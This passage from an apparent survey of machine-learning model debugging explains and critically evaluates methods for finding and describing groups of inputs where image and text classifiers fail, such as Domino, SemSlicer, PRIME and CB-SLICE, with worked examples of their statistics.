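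The researchers trained classifiers with three planted weaknesses. In the first, medical devices tended to appear in images without a collapsed lung, and the method returned words such as "tube" and "line". In the second, the training data had few side views of enlarged hearts, and the most distinctive word was "lateral". In the third, many frontal views had wrong labels, and the word "portable" kept appearing. When the researchers analysed all the test images together in this third case, without first finding a slice, they got only the unhelpful word "normal".

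A word such as "portable" may still need a lot of interpretation. Liu and colleagues knew that they had corrupted the labels of frontal views, and that portable machines usually take such views. A hospital engineer who did not know this might look for a fault in the portable machines. Counting words can also miss their meaning, since a report that says "no chest tube" still contains "tube".

The experiment was also easier than real use because the method produced up to five slices and the researchers reported the one that best matched the planted weakness. A tester looking for an unknown weakness would have to read the words for every slice without knowing which to trust.

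### Changing one property at a time

All these methods describe images that already belong to a group, so they can find a property that accompanies the failures without causing them. Detect, a tool introduced in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026), changes a property and checks how the classifier's output changes. It uses StyleGAN, an image generator with thousands of internal numbers called channels. Changing one channel may make a face's eyebrows thicker or the light warmer while leaving most of the face unchanged.

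To test a classifier that detects glasses, Detect generates a face and finds the channels that most affect the classifier's score. It changes one of these channels by a fixed amount, in the direction that should lower the score, and regenerates the face. If the score falls by more than 40%, Detect keeps the channel for the next step.

A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text, then receives the original face, the changed face and a mask showing where they differ. It only has to answer whether the relevant property, the glasses, has changed, not describe the change freely. Detect repeats this for several faces and takes the majority answer. If the channel lowers the score without changing the glasses, Detect labels the channel spurious.

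Chen and colleagues compared two glasses classifiers, both more than 99% accurate. Of the channels that repeatedly had a large effect on the first, a ResNet50, 68 changed the glasses and 36 did not. For the second, which used a vision transformer called SWAG, 39 did and 56 did not. The leading spurious channels for ResNet50 involved attributes such as eyebrow height, clothing and frame style, while those for SWAG involved face width and lighting. These descriptions can't be obtained from the yes-or-no question, so someone or something still has to describe each channel.

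This is stronger evidence than a word that is common among failures, because the score fell when the channel changed. But changing a channel doesn't perfectly isolate one property, since it may alter the eyebrows and also slightly darken the glasses. Chen and colleagues count a channel as relevant if it clearly changes the glasses and ignore small side effects, so they may miss some spurious influences. A 40% fall in the score also doesn't necessarily make the classifier wrong. If a face with glasses scores 10 and any score above 0 means "glasses", the classifier is still right when the score falls to 5.

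Detect needs a generator suited to the images and a vision-language model that can interpret them. For dog breeds, the researchers left out the vision-language step because a general-purpose model could not reliably identify the features that define a breed. Detect also describes one channel, while a DeepTheia cell may differ from its neighbour in many properties at once. Adapting Detect to digits would mean redrawing a 5 with thinner strokes but the same slant and size, then checking whether the classifier starts to misclassify it.

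### How descriptions go wrong

Suppose a cell contains 40 misread 5s with thin strokes and a detached top bar, and someone describes them as "5s with thin strokes". The description fits all 40, but it is too broad if it also fits 300 of the 960 other 5s. Testing it against random digits would hardly reveal this, so the digits used for comparison should also be 5s, preferably from neighbouring cells.

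Rezaei and colleagues automate this comparison with AUROC, the chance that a random member of the group matches the description better than a random outsider of the same class, with ties counting as half. If each 5 either fits the description or doesn't, "thin strokes" scores 1 − ½ × 300/960, or 0.84. If adding "and a detached top bar" leaves only ten outsiders that fit, the score rises to 0.99.

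Other descriptions fit the typical members but not the rest. Methods that average a group's embeddings are prone to this, because the average may be close to most images but far from a few. Rezaei and colleagues therefore look at both the mean and the spread of the similarity scores between a description and the group's images. Ten images that all score 0.26 have the same mean as eight that score 0.30 and two that score 0.10, but the standard deviation is 0 in the first case and 0.08 in the second. A low spread is not enough by itself, since a description like "a photo" might fit every image equally badly.

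Laina and colleagues' test also detects descriptions that fit only part of a group, if the test images come from the whole group and not only its clearest examples. If a description fits 60% of the members and people guess on the others, they will be right about 80% of the time.

A description can also fit every member of a slice but name something as common among correct answers as among errors, like the snow in the earlier stop-sign example. Suppose the detector misses 100 of 1,000 stop signs, including 32 of the 320 in snow, so its error rate is 10% with or without snow. The slice contains 20 of those 32 misses.

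The performance gap would expose the mistake because it covers all the photographs that fit the description, and here it is 0. Comparing this slice with correct answers, as in Liu and colleagues' method, would not be enough. All 20 images in the slice show snow, compared with 32% of the correctly detected signs (288 of 900), so "snow" would look distinctive simply because the tool had put similar images together.

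Rezaei and colleagues tried a version of this with Domino, using its descriptions to retrieve new photographs. These were easier for the tested model than the original groups. The descriptions may have missed what made the groups hard, or CLIP may have retrieved photographs that did not fit the descriptions.

Finally, a description may reflect the describing model more than the tested one. "Tennis ball" for a group of felt objects reflects what the captioning program had learned to name. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue that descriptions from a separate language model are only indirectly related to the source of an error and can carry over that model's biases. Eyuboglu and colleagues raise a similar concern about CLIP. It learned from pictures and text on the web, so Domino might be less likely to find or name a failure that affects a group of people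 poorly represented in that material.

A second describing model can expose an odd choice of words, but two models trained on similar data may make the same mistake. A better way to check whether the tested model responds to the named property is to change that property and observe the model, as Detect does. A description can still be useful without matching anything inside the model. If a detector misses more stop signs in snow, the field team knows where to collect photographs, even if the detector is responding to the dim light rather than the snow.

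### Different examples, different descriptions

Even a description that passes these checks may hold only for the data it came from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied a language network called BERT by reading the ten sentences that most activated a given unit. For unit 221, the top sentences from a collection of online questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described events, and those from novels described characters taking out documents, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who had seen only one collection could have given the unit a clear but misleading name.

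Other units behaved similarly, averaging 2.5 distinct patterns each across four collections. This is partly because each collection occupies its own region of BERT's embedding space, so the sentences furthest along a direction in one collection need not resemble those furthest along it in another. But sentences close together in the space tend to be alike, so each set of ten looks meaningful.

The researchers also mixed in sets of sentences that had nothing to do with a particular unit, without telling the annotators which were which:

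| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a unit | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% | 18% |
| Sentences drawn at random | 14% | 38% |

At least one of two annotators found a pattern in about half of the randomly drawn sets. A single tester who describes what a group has in common may therefore be describing a coincidence. Different people also often describe the same group differently.

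In BERT, randomly chosen directions, which are weighted sums of activations, produced patterns as often as single units did. Each axis of DeepTheia's feature maps is also a weighted sum of activations. So if a tester sees that the 5s at one end of an axis are all thin, this is weak evidence that the axis measures thickness.

The effect may be smaller for digits, because two collections of handwritten 5s are probably more alike than novels and encyclopedia articles. Bolukbasi and colleagues did not test images, but their main recommendation, to check an interpretation on several datasets, is easy to follow here. A tester could describe a cell using MNIST digits, place 5s from another source on the same map, and ask people to use the description to pick out the new digits that fall in that cell. The new digits should include unaltered handwriting, because the images DeepTheia redraws may share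 quirks from that process.

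## Whether conclusions drawn from a group are correct

A description that lets people pick out new members of a group can still be wrong about where the model fails. Johnson and colleagues ran what they believe was the first study of whether slice-finding tools lead people to form correct hypotheses about where a model fails.

### Checking what people concluded

The researchers trained a ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network, to identify which of 91 kinds of object appear in everyday photographs from the COCO collection. They planted no weaknesses because they wanted people to interpret the model's natural errors. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four from a baseline that randomly picked photographs in which the model missed the object, for a total of 60 slices.

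Fifteen computer science students with some training in machine learning judged 12 slices each, with three students judging each slice. They did not know which method had produced it. For each slice, they saw 20 photographs, with red borders around those in which the model had missed the object, and 40 random photographs of the same object for comparison. They then described one kind of photograph on which they thought the model did badly, marked the photographs in the slice that fitted the description, and rated how hard the slice was to describe.

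To check each of the 180 failure hypotheses, the researchers used CLIP to rank the test photographs of the relevant object by their similarity to the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched it. For "people feeding a giraffe", for example, a photograph had to show a person, with food either in the person's hands or in the giraffe's mouth. They compared the model's accuracy on these photographs with its accuracy on the 100 photographs closest to "a photo of" the object, and counted the hypothesis as correct if the gap was above 20 percentage points. They left out 44 hypotheses with fewer than 15 matching photographs.

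| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Pictures fitting the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Overall, 70 of the 136 remaining hypotheses were correct. Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant at all seven thresholds tested, from 10 to 40 points, while PlaneSpot's was significant at only one.

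Showing a random sample of errors worked fairly well for a method that does no grouping. This makes sense because the sample contains each kind of error in roughly its true proportion. If half the giraffes a model misses are partly hidden, but only a tenth of all giraffes are, the model probably misses hidden giraffes more often.

Domino may not really have done better than PlaneSpot, since the difference narrowly missed significance. If it did, the reason isn't clear, because the two tools use different features and cluster them differently. Domino did not give errors less weight. It ran with γ = 10, so a prediction that fits one slice twice as well as another counts 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much.

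### Easy to describe and still wrong

Participants found the slices from both tools easier to describe than random errors, and their descriptions matched more of the pictures. But the number of matching pictures was almost uncorrelated with the performance gap (rank correlation 0.08) and with whether the hypothesis was correct (0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 pictures matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two tools.

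As with the stop signs in snow, a slice may leave out most of the correct answers. For example, suppose a model detects 900 of 1,000 objects, including 180 of the 200 on grass. Its accuracy is 90% both overall and on grass, so the gap is zero. If a slice-finding algorithm returns 16 of the 20 missed objects on grass and 4 of the 180 detected ones, a participant sees 20 pictures of objects on grass, 16 of them with red borders, and reasonably concludes that the model fails on grass.

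The algorithm selected 80% of the misses on grass but only about 2.2% of the detections, so a miss was 36 times as likely to appear in the slice. In general:

odds of a miss in the slice = odds of a miss in the whole group × (share of misses selected ÷ share of detections selected)

On grass as a whole, the odds of a miss are 20 to 180, or 1 to 9. Multiplying by 36 gives the 4 to 1 that the participant sees. The participant cannot work out the true odds from the slice without knowing how many pictures the algorithm left out.

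A real weakness could produce the same slice. If the model detected only 100 of the 200 objects on grass, the gap would be 0.40, and the algorithm could still return 16 misses and 4 detections. The participant could not tell from the 20 pictures alone which situation applied.

Plumb and colleagues warned of this problem in 2022, but their main tests, on synthetic images, were unlikely to reveal it. Their models had almost 0% accuracy inside the planted blindspots and 99% outside them, so there were few ordinary errors that a tool could combine into a misleading group. On average, only 2% to 9% of the groups that the four tools returned matched no planted blindspot.

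The tools found 43% to 88% of the planted blindspots in the synthetic images, but only 9% to 48% in real photographs, even though the researchers relaxed the criteria. They could not calculate how many of the groups returned for the photographs were false, because the models probably had other weaknesses that nobody had listed.

### Different readers, different conclusions

The three people who saw the same slice often came to different conclusions. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 10 of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. For one of these, all three wrote that the model fails on broccoli on pizza. Two of the three agreed on another 18 slices, and all three differed on the remaining 12.

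Johnson and colleagues counted two descriptions as equivalent if at least one of two annotators thought they were. By this rule, 48 of 120 pairs were equivalent. Both annotators judged only 26 pairs equivalent, so requiring both to agree would have shown even less consistency. However, the annotators had to treat "a photo of children eating broccoli" and "photos of broccoli and small children" as different. A company could respond to either description by collecting much the same photographs, so some of the differences between descriptions would matter little in practice.

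The instructions also added to the disagreement by asking for a single group per slice. In a pilot without this restriction, people often joined two groups with "or", such as giraffes in silhouette or giraffes next to a striped animal. If a slice mixes two groups, people who see both may still disagree about which one to name. A tester working alone would record only one of them, while a team could record and measure every candidate.

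### How reliable the percentages are

The share of correct hypotheses depends heavily on how the researchers chose the photographs for the check. The model detected 88% of the broccoli in the 100 photographs closest to "a photo of broccoli", but only 58% in the whole test set. The researchers suspect that CLIP ranks clear, unobstructed views closer to that phrase. Suppose the model detects 60% of the broccoli in photographs that fit some description. The hypothesis that it does worse on these photographs is correct if the comparison is with the 88% (a gap of 0.28), but wrong if it is with the 58% (a gap of −0.02).

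Johnson and colleagues tried both comparisons. They also tried a third method, which looked for photographs that fit the description better than they fit the object's name, and compared them with the whole class:

| Source of the slice | Main method | Compared with the whole class | Third method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |

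The order of the three sources stayed the same, and correctness was still unrelated to how many pictures fitted the description, so these findings are more reliable than any single percentage.

The small samples also make individual verdicts uncertain. If a model detects 60% of the objects in 15 photographs, the margin of error is about 25 percentage points either way, wider than the 20-point threshold. With 40 photographs, the margin is still about 15 points.

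Leaving out hypotheses that were hard to check may have favoured the tools. The published percentages and standard errors fit 32 correct out of 44 for Domino, 20 out of 41 for PlaneSpot and 18 out of 51 for random errors. An appendix lists slightly different totals, which add up to 138 instead of 136. Each source started with 60 hypotheses, so more were left out for the two tools than for random errors. If all the missing ones were wrong, the shares correct would be 53%, 33% and 30%. Domino would still be well ahead, but PlaneSpot would be barely better than random errors. Domino's 44 hypotheses concern at most 20 slices, so they are not 44 independent tests.

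The participants were students, the model was small and is now old, and the photographs showed familiar objects. A radiologist looking at X-rays might notice things that a student would miss. Participants also could not test their descriptions on other photographs, although several said they wanted to.

No one appears to have repeated the study with domain experts or a newer model. Later user studies of similar tools have mostly addressed easier questions. In *HiBug2* (2025), four practitioners compared a new tool with its predecessor, and all four preferred the new one on every criterion, including usefulness for debugging. Their preferences do not show whether the weaknesses reported by the new tool were real.

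*VISLIX* (2025) describes experts examining the errors of a car detector. One searched for "Car in the snow weather" and moved a slider until the slice contained five false alarms and eight missed cars. The reported precision of 0.38 and recall of 0.27 imply that it also contained three correct detections. The expert concluded that snow, tree branches and low visibility can impair the detector. That conclusion is plausible, but a hand-adjusted slice of 16 cases is weak evidence, for the same reason as the 20 pictures on grass. Another expert noticed that some apparent false alarms were real cars that the labeller had missed, so even a carefully measured gap can come from bad labels.

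An earlier experiment also suggests that describing a slice is not enough. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) used Domino's automatic descriptions of an image classifier's errors to find new photographs on the web. The classifier failed on 8.6% of the photographs found with one set of descriptions and 7.3% with another, compared with 1.3% of generic photographs of the same objects and 11.5% of ImageNet's own photographs. The rates for the two sets exclude descriptions that were nonsensical or did not name the right object, which made up 62% of one set and 33% of the other. The description "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom" made sense, but the classifier failed on only 10% of new photographs that fitted it.

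The same researchers built AdaVision, a tool that lets people test a description on new photographs and then revise it. The classifier failed on 28.5% of new photographs that fitted AdaVision's descriptions. The comparison somewhat favours AdaVision, because the researchers used the five descriptions per object with the most failures. But it suggests that people can reach better conclusions when they see results beyond the original slice. In another test, AdaVision's users found that a commercial detector misses stop signs partly covered by snow, a more precise hypothesis than "stop signs in snow".

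### Collecting every input that fits

To measure the performance gap exactly, a tester needs all the inputs that fit a description, including those the model handled correctly. In the grass example, that means all 200 objects on grass, which are hard to find when nobody has labelled the photographs by background.

*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, which does this for text. In one example, a developer sees a classifier flag a few harmless comments about Muslims as toxic and suspects a general problem. Searching for "muslim" or "islam" would miss relevant comments that use neither word, so SemSlicer turns the topic into a yes-or-no question. In the configuration the researchers used to look for weak groups, GPT-4 labels eight sample comments "yes" or "no", and a smaller model uses these as examples to label every comment in the dataset. The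 developer can then compare the classifier's accuracy on the "yes" comments with its overall accuracy. Labeling 6,000 comments takes about 13.5 minutes and costs about $1.70, compared with the researchers' estimate of $432 for crowdworkers.

The smaller model sometimes answers wrongly. Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 groups whose members were already known. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a tool finds most members of a group and includes few outsiders. The average was 71.6%, ranging from 30% for comments about men to 97% for book reviews. The average rose to 75.9% when one of the researchers helped write the question. Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the original labels. When the researchers examined 40 comments that SemSlicer seemed to have included wrongly, they judged that 24 did belong.

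Despite these mistakes, SemSlicer identified all seven groups on which the classifiers did significantly worse. It also wrongly flagged one group, comments about gay people. The classifier's true accuracy on these comments was 70.6%, slightly above its average, but its accuracy on SemSlicer's version of the group was 63.8%. One likely explanation is that SemSlicer also included comments about trans people, on which the classifier's accuracy was only 53.3%. A group containing all the comments about gay or trans people would have an F1 score of about 70% and an accuracy of about 63%, close to the reported 69.7% and 63.8%.

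Outsiders can also hide a real weakness. Suppose a model is right on 60% of a small group and 90% of everything else. If half of the inputs a tool collects are outsiders, the measured accuracy will be 75%, and a gap of about 30 percentage points will shrink to about 15. With a threshold of 20 points, the tester would wrongly reject the hypothesis that the model is weak on this group.

The threshold also affects the result. Only one of the seven weak groups had a gap above 20 points. The toxicity classifier was 87.3% accurate on comments about women, compared with 93.5% overall, which is a gap of only about six points but nearly twice the error rate. Yang and colleagues tested whether a difference was statistically significant, whereas Johnson and colleagues tested whether it was large. When a model is already very accurate, a fixed 20-point threshold will miss many weaknesses that a developer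 would want to know about.

Collecting all the inputs that match a description can also show that the description was not what the tester meant. A researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained gendered pronouns. The researcher realised they were actually interested in power imbalances between people, and agreed with most of the results after SemSlicer searched for those instead.

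### Starting from the hypothesis

*GH-ESD* describes a tool from Apple that does not need an initial group. A language model lists conditions that might make a task difficult, such as "bicycle at night", and adds more based on captions of sample images. A vision-language model then checks every object, whether or not the detector got it right, and gives each hypothesis a matching score:

score = probability of "yes" ÷ (probability of "yes" + probability of "no")

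If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.75. The tool then tests whether errors become more common as the score rises. It sorts the objects with scores above 0.5, moves a window along the list, and fits a straight line to the errors in each window. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2, meaning the error rate rises more than two percentage points for each 0.1 increase in the score. The grass hypothesis should fail this test, because the error rate is 10% however clearly the object is on grass.

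A hypothesis can pass on its trend without showing a performance gap, though. If the error rate rose from 2% at a score of 0.5 to 12% at 0.9, the slope would be 0.25 and the hypothesis would pass, even if the detector's overall error rate was 15%. Choosing the steepest window also makes chance results more likely. If a window contains five objects with scores from 0.90 to 0.94, and the detector fails only on the one scoring 0.94, the slope is 20, a hundred times the threshold. Wider windows reduce this problem. The developers also tried a test based on rank correlation and statistical significance, which gave almost the same overall result.

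The evaluation used photographs in which experts had identified 21 kinds of detection failure. The tool returned 102 hypotheses. Another language model classified 74% of them as matching a known kind of failure, and these matches covered 90% of the known kinds. HiBug2, which combines simple tags, returned 3,666 combinations, of which 36% matched, covering 71% of the known kinds. Most of the tool's advantage over HiBug2 probably comes from better hypotheses, since the trend test improved the F1 score by an average of only 3.7% over a simple error-rate threshold.

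The 74% is not comparable to Domino's 73% in the student study. For this benchmark, the researchers replaced every prediction outside the known failures with the correct answer, which removed the scattered ordinary errors that can produce misleading groups. They also counted a hypothesis as correct if its wording matched an expert's description, without measuring a performance gap for it.

The vision-language model can also misjudge which objects fit a kind of failure. Among the ten highest-scoring objects for each known kind of failure, an average of 73% belonged, compared with 63% for HiBug2. In a separate test on outlining objects, none of the top ten objects for surfboards on land belonged.

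The researchers also used one hypothesis, that the detector misses bicycles partly hidden by a person, to retrain a detector. Its average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining on bicycle photographs. However, the targeted retraining used a learning rate five times as high, so the hypothesis may not account for all of the improvement.

### Testing many hypotheses at once

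If a tool proposes hundreds of hypotheses, some will look right by chance. A test that wrongly accepts 5% of false hypotheses will pass about five out of every 100. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured how often this error occurs when language models look for patterns in the behaviour of text and image generators, such as prompts that produce too many cats of one colour. When the language models relied on their own judgement, the estimated share of false discoveries ranged from about 40% to nearly 100%, depending on the method.

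The researchers then used half of the queries to find hypotheses and the other half to test them, with a standard of evidence that accounts for the number of possible hypotheses. This reduced the share of discoveries that were false to around their target of 10%, but it also produced an average of 36% fewer true discoveries for the same number of queries. They recovered some of this loss with a new method, DISCO, which sets the standard according to the number of hypotheses actually tested.

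A hypothesis that passes such a test may still hold only for the data used, as the descriptions of BERT's units did. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) presents a method for describing how two language models differ, and also tests how well each validated hypothesis works on prompts from other contexts.

People who interpret groups of images face the same problem if they check their hypotheses on the images that suggested them. With a fixed test set, a tester could set aside half of the images before running the grouping tool and use that half only to measure the gaps. Rare weaknesses would then be harder to confirm. If 30 images in the whole set show stop signs in snow, about 15 would be available for the check, and the margin of error could again be around 25 points.

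## Features chosen to be readable from the start

A tester who groups inputs by learned features has to work out afterwards what each group means. Testers can avoid this step by building the groups from properties that already have names. For example, if a map cell is defined to hold thin, left-leaning 5s, a colleague can collect more of them, and a program can measure how often the model fails on them. The names can come from experts, the settings of a simulator, or a program that tags photographs with everyday words.

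### How experts defined the digit features

The hand-defined features that DeepTheia competes with come from Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues, in *DeepHyperion* (2021). Three of the researchers started with 30 digits, arranged so that two people saw each one. They made up properties as they went and rated each digit on a five-point scale, from very thin to very thick strokes, for example. They proposed boldness, smoothness (the absence of sharp angles) and discontinuity, and added rotation when they met to settle disagreements. After rating 600 more digits, they tried several ways of measuring each property and kept the one that correlated best with the ratings:

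| Property | Best measurement | Pilot ratings within one point | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boldness | Luminosity: number of light pixels | 100% | 0.67 |
| Discontinuity | Moves: total distance between the ends of consecutive strokes | 100% | 0.90 |
| Rotation | Orientation: slope of a straight line fitted to the non-black pixels | not measured | 0.43 |
| Smoothness | Average angle of the curves that trace the digit | 66% | 0.05 |

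Smoothness was dropped, with good reason. Two people's ratings of it were within one point of each other 66% of the time, which is not much agreement, since random choices on a five-point scale would be that close 52% of the time.

Each DeepHyperion map uses two of the remaining features as axes. The map of orientation and boldness shows that the classifier very often misreads thin, left-leaning 5s. A developer can act on this immediately, for instance by counting how many such 5s the training set contains.

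The procedure also checks whether a measurement follows what people see, which DeepTheia's does not. The orientation measurement does so only partly, since its correlation of 0.43 with people's ratings means that it accounts for about 18% of the variation in them. One reason may be that a long top bar can tilt the fitted line even if the digit stands upright. Yet orientation and boldness had the lowest impurity of the three hand-defined pairs, so a feature can separate failures well without measuring quite what its name suggests, even when people chose the name.

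Rating an image took up to a minute, as Zohdinasab and colleagues report in their later paper, so the three assessors shared at most ten hours of work on the 600 digits. Finding a measurement is harder than rating the images. All three assessors could talk about smoothness, but none of the measurements they tried captured it, even though digits are about as simple as images get. The researchers concede that their method "can be challenging" for systems with complex inputs or outputs.

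They had a different difficulty with a simulated self-driving car. Four assessors rated virtual roads for the sharpness of their turns, their complexity and the range of directions they covered. A map based on the sharpest turn and the number of turns had no region where the car reliably failed. Such regions appeared clearly only when an axis described the car's behaviour, such as how close it drove to the edge of its lane. That feature is easy to understand, but failure here means leaving the lane, so the feature comes close to measuring failure itself and does little to explain it.

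### Failures as conditions on a simulator

A simulator has named settings, so nobody has to invent measurements. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022) presents SEDE, a tool for models trained partly on simulated images and then tested on real ones. Engineers now inspect the real images that cause failures and judge for themselves what went wrong. SEDE instead produces a logical expression over the simulator's settings, such as "head turned more than 40° to the left and chin raised more than 10°" (an invented example).

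SEDE starts from clusters of real images on which the model failed. For each cluster, an evolutionary search generates many varied simulated images related to it, some of which the model gets right. A rule-learning program then looks for conditions on the simulator's settings that separate the wrong answers from the right ones.

Including correct answers guards against the mistake about stop signs in snow. If the detector does equally well with and without snow, "snow" alone can't separate its failures from its successes. A tester can also generate new images that satisfy a rule and measure the model's accuracy on them, without searching a photograph collection for matches.

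The rule can only include conditions the simulator can vary, though. If a model fails on drivers who wear face masks and the simulator has no masks, SEDE can at best find another condition that tends to accompany masks. The simulated images must also resemble real ones closely enough that the model fails on both for the same reason.

### Searching combinations of tags

Most photograph collections have no simulator behind them. PRIME, the tool by Rezaei and colleagues, gets its names from the Recognize Anything Model, a network that tags a photograph with words such as "grass", "zoo" or "orange". For each class of object, PRIME discards rare tags, which leaves about 100, and then tries every combination of up to four. It reports a set of tags S as a failure if S meets three conditions:

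number of images with every tag in S ≥ s

accuracy on those images ≤ accuracy on the whole class − a

for each tag t in S: accuracy when t is no longer required ≥ accuracy with S + b

The second condition sets a threshold, a, for the performance gap. PRIME computes the gap over all the photographs that carry the tags, including those the model classified correctly, so it avoids the selection problem that affects slices. The third condition removes tags that add nothing. Dropping any one tag must raise accuracy by at least 10 percentage points when there are two tags, 5 points when there are three, and 2.5 points when there are four.

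PRIME reports, for example, that the tested model recognised 86.23% of apes overall. On new photographs, its accuracy was between 69% and 73% when the tags included "hang", "branch" or "black", about 55% or 56% when they included any two of these, and 41.18% when they included all three. Someone checking one tag at a time would have missed this most severe drop.

On Living17, a collection of 88,400 animal photographs in 17 classes, PRIME found 132 failing combinations of tags in under five minutes. Each combination had to include at least 30 photographs and show a drop in accuracy of at least 30 points. With 100 tags, each class has about 4.1 million possible combinations of up to four tags. Most will have too few photographs to qualify, but with so many candidates, some will meet both thresholds by chance.

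Rezaei and colleagues therefore checked the combinations on photographs that the search had not used. About 86% of the combinations still showed a drop of at least 25 points. For combinations of three tags, the average drop on the new photographs was 26.82 points, below the search's 30-point minimum. Such shrinkage is normal when a search keeps only the most extreme results, and most of the effect remained. The researchers also used an image generator to make pictures of animals from captions based on the tags, and the model generally did worse on pictures made from the captions for failing combinations.

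Readable descriptions can lead a tester to suspect wrong labels before opening any pictures. The model recognised 89.58% of cats, but only 28.57% of those tagged "bengal tiger" and "walk". Other failing tags for cats were "zoo" and "enclosure". Some of these photographs may well show tigers mislabelled as cats, in which case the error is in the labels rather than the model. The list of failures for cats also contains the combination "tiger" and "walk", with the same accuracy. It probably covers the same photographs, so 132 combinations do not amount to 132 separate problems.

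PRIME depends on accurate tags. On 100 butterfly photographs, an average of 86.85% of the tags that the network assigned were correct, and it found 81.85% of those it should have assigned. These errors compound when a search combines several tags. If they were independent, a search for three tags would find only about 55% of the photographs that have all three, and about a third of its results would be wrong. Even a correct tag can be ambiguous. In a photograph of a fox, "white" may refer to the fox, the snow or a wall. The network learned from everyday pictures, so Rezaei and colleagues expect PRIME to do less well on specialised ones, such as medical scans, until better taggers exist for them.

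### Scoring each concept by how often it goes with failure

CAFD, by Abbasishahkoo and colleagues, uses names to predict failures rather than to describe them. Its central quantity is the Concept Failure Ratio:

CFR = misclassified training images with the concept ÷ all training images with the concept

If 400 training images contain snow and the model misclassifies 20 of them, the ratio for "snow" is 0.05. That is bad if the model fails on 1% of all images and good if it fails on 10%. If the relevant inputs are all the training images, the performance gap is the ratio minus the overall failure rate.

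For each new image, CAFD uses CLIP's embedding space to find the ten concepts that fit best, then looks up their ratios. It passes these to a logistic regression, together with the model's output, a measure of the model's uncertainty, and a score for how well similar training images support the model's answer. The regression ranks unlabelled images by how likely they are to reveal a failure. Its weights showed that the concept ratios and the support score were the most influential inputs.

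With a budget of 500 ImageNet images, CAFD's choices covered about 405 of the clusters that the researchers count as faults, while the best competing method covered about 380. The paper reports a 21% improvement because it divides the difference by the number of clusters the competitor missed. Relative to the number the competitor covered, the improvement is less than 7%.

This is some evidence that named concepts carry information about failures, but it doesn't show that the concepts explain them, because CAFD works without anyone reading the ratios. The ratio also doesn't account for class, so "whiskers" might score high only because the model confuses cats with dogs, whatever else is in the picture. PRIME avoids this by comparing photographs within one class. CAFD also gives every image ten concepts, even when the tenth fits badly.

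### A model that predicts through concepts

A tag may describe a photograph accurately without having any influence on the model. PRIME can show that a model does badly on black apes hanging from branches, but not that the model detects branches at all. Konforti and colleagues avoid this problem by using a different kind of model. Their tool, CB-SLICE (2026), works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of concepts from the image and then predict the class from that list alone. For a bird, the list might include "medium size" and "lake". If the final answer is wrong, the model either got a concept wrong or predicted the wrong class from correct concepts.

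CB-SLICE first looks for the concepts that matter most to the errors. It intervenes on each concept in turn, setting it to absent and then to present, and records how far the model's answer moves:

score = (1 − c) × D(answer if absent, original answer) + c × D(answer if present, original answer)

Here c is the probability the model gives to the concept, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of class probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Suppose the model is 80% sure that a bird is of medium size, treats the concept as present, and answers "waterbird" with a probability of 0.9. The concept is already treated as present, so setting it to present changes nothing. Setting it to absent lowers the probability of "waterbird" to 0.4, a divergence of about 0.75, so the score is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. CB-SLICE averages these scores over the misclassified images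 of each class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts.

The formula can give a low rank to a concept that the model gets wrong with high confidence. If the model's confidence about the size were 99%, the score would be 0.01 × 0.75, or 0.0075, although correcting the concept would change the answer just as much.

CB-SLICE next clusters the misclassified images by their predicted concepts, favouring clusters whose members have the same true concepts and the same predicted ones. It then intervenes again, this time recording which concepts most affect whether an image belongs to its cluster. The top concepts become the cluster's keywords, each marked as correctly or incorrectly predicted.

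Those marks can point to different repairs. In one cluster, the model mistook landbirds for waterbirds after wrongly predicting "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in that collection are waterbirds. The water in the background could not fully explain the errors, because the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. This model needs to get better at judging size. In another experiment, a model trained to add two digits recognised both digits in a pair of 1s but gave the wrong sum, because 90% of such pairs in training were red and these were not. That model needs more training examples of pairs of 1s in other colours. A caption for either group of pictures would not have shown the developer which repair was needed.

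Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four collections with two known weaknesses each. The table gives the share of a group's ten most typical images that belonged to the matching weakness, followed by the share of the whole group, both for concept models trained in a single stage:

| Images | Top ten, CB-SLICE | Top ten, Domino | Whole group, CB-SLICE | Whole group, Domino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
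| Birds on land or water | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Celebrity portraits | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Pairs of digits | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

CB-SLICE's lead is large, but two aspects of the test helped it. It clusters only errors, whereas Domino also has to handle correct answers, and the researchers suggest this is a likely reason for the difference. CB-SLICE's vocabulary also included the concepts behind the weaknesses. For example, the researchers added the backgrounds to the list of bird concepts and "red" to the list for digits. They did not test what happens when such a concept is missing, and they leave incomplete lists to future work. They also did not ask people to use the keywords to recognise a group or predict the model's errors.

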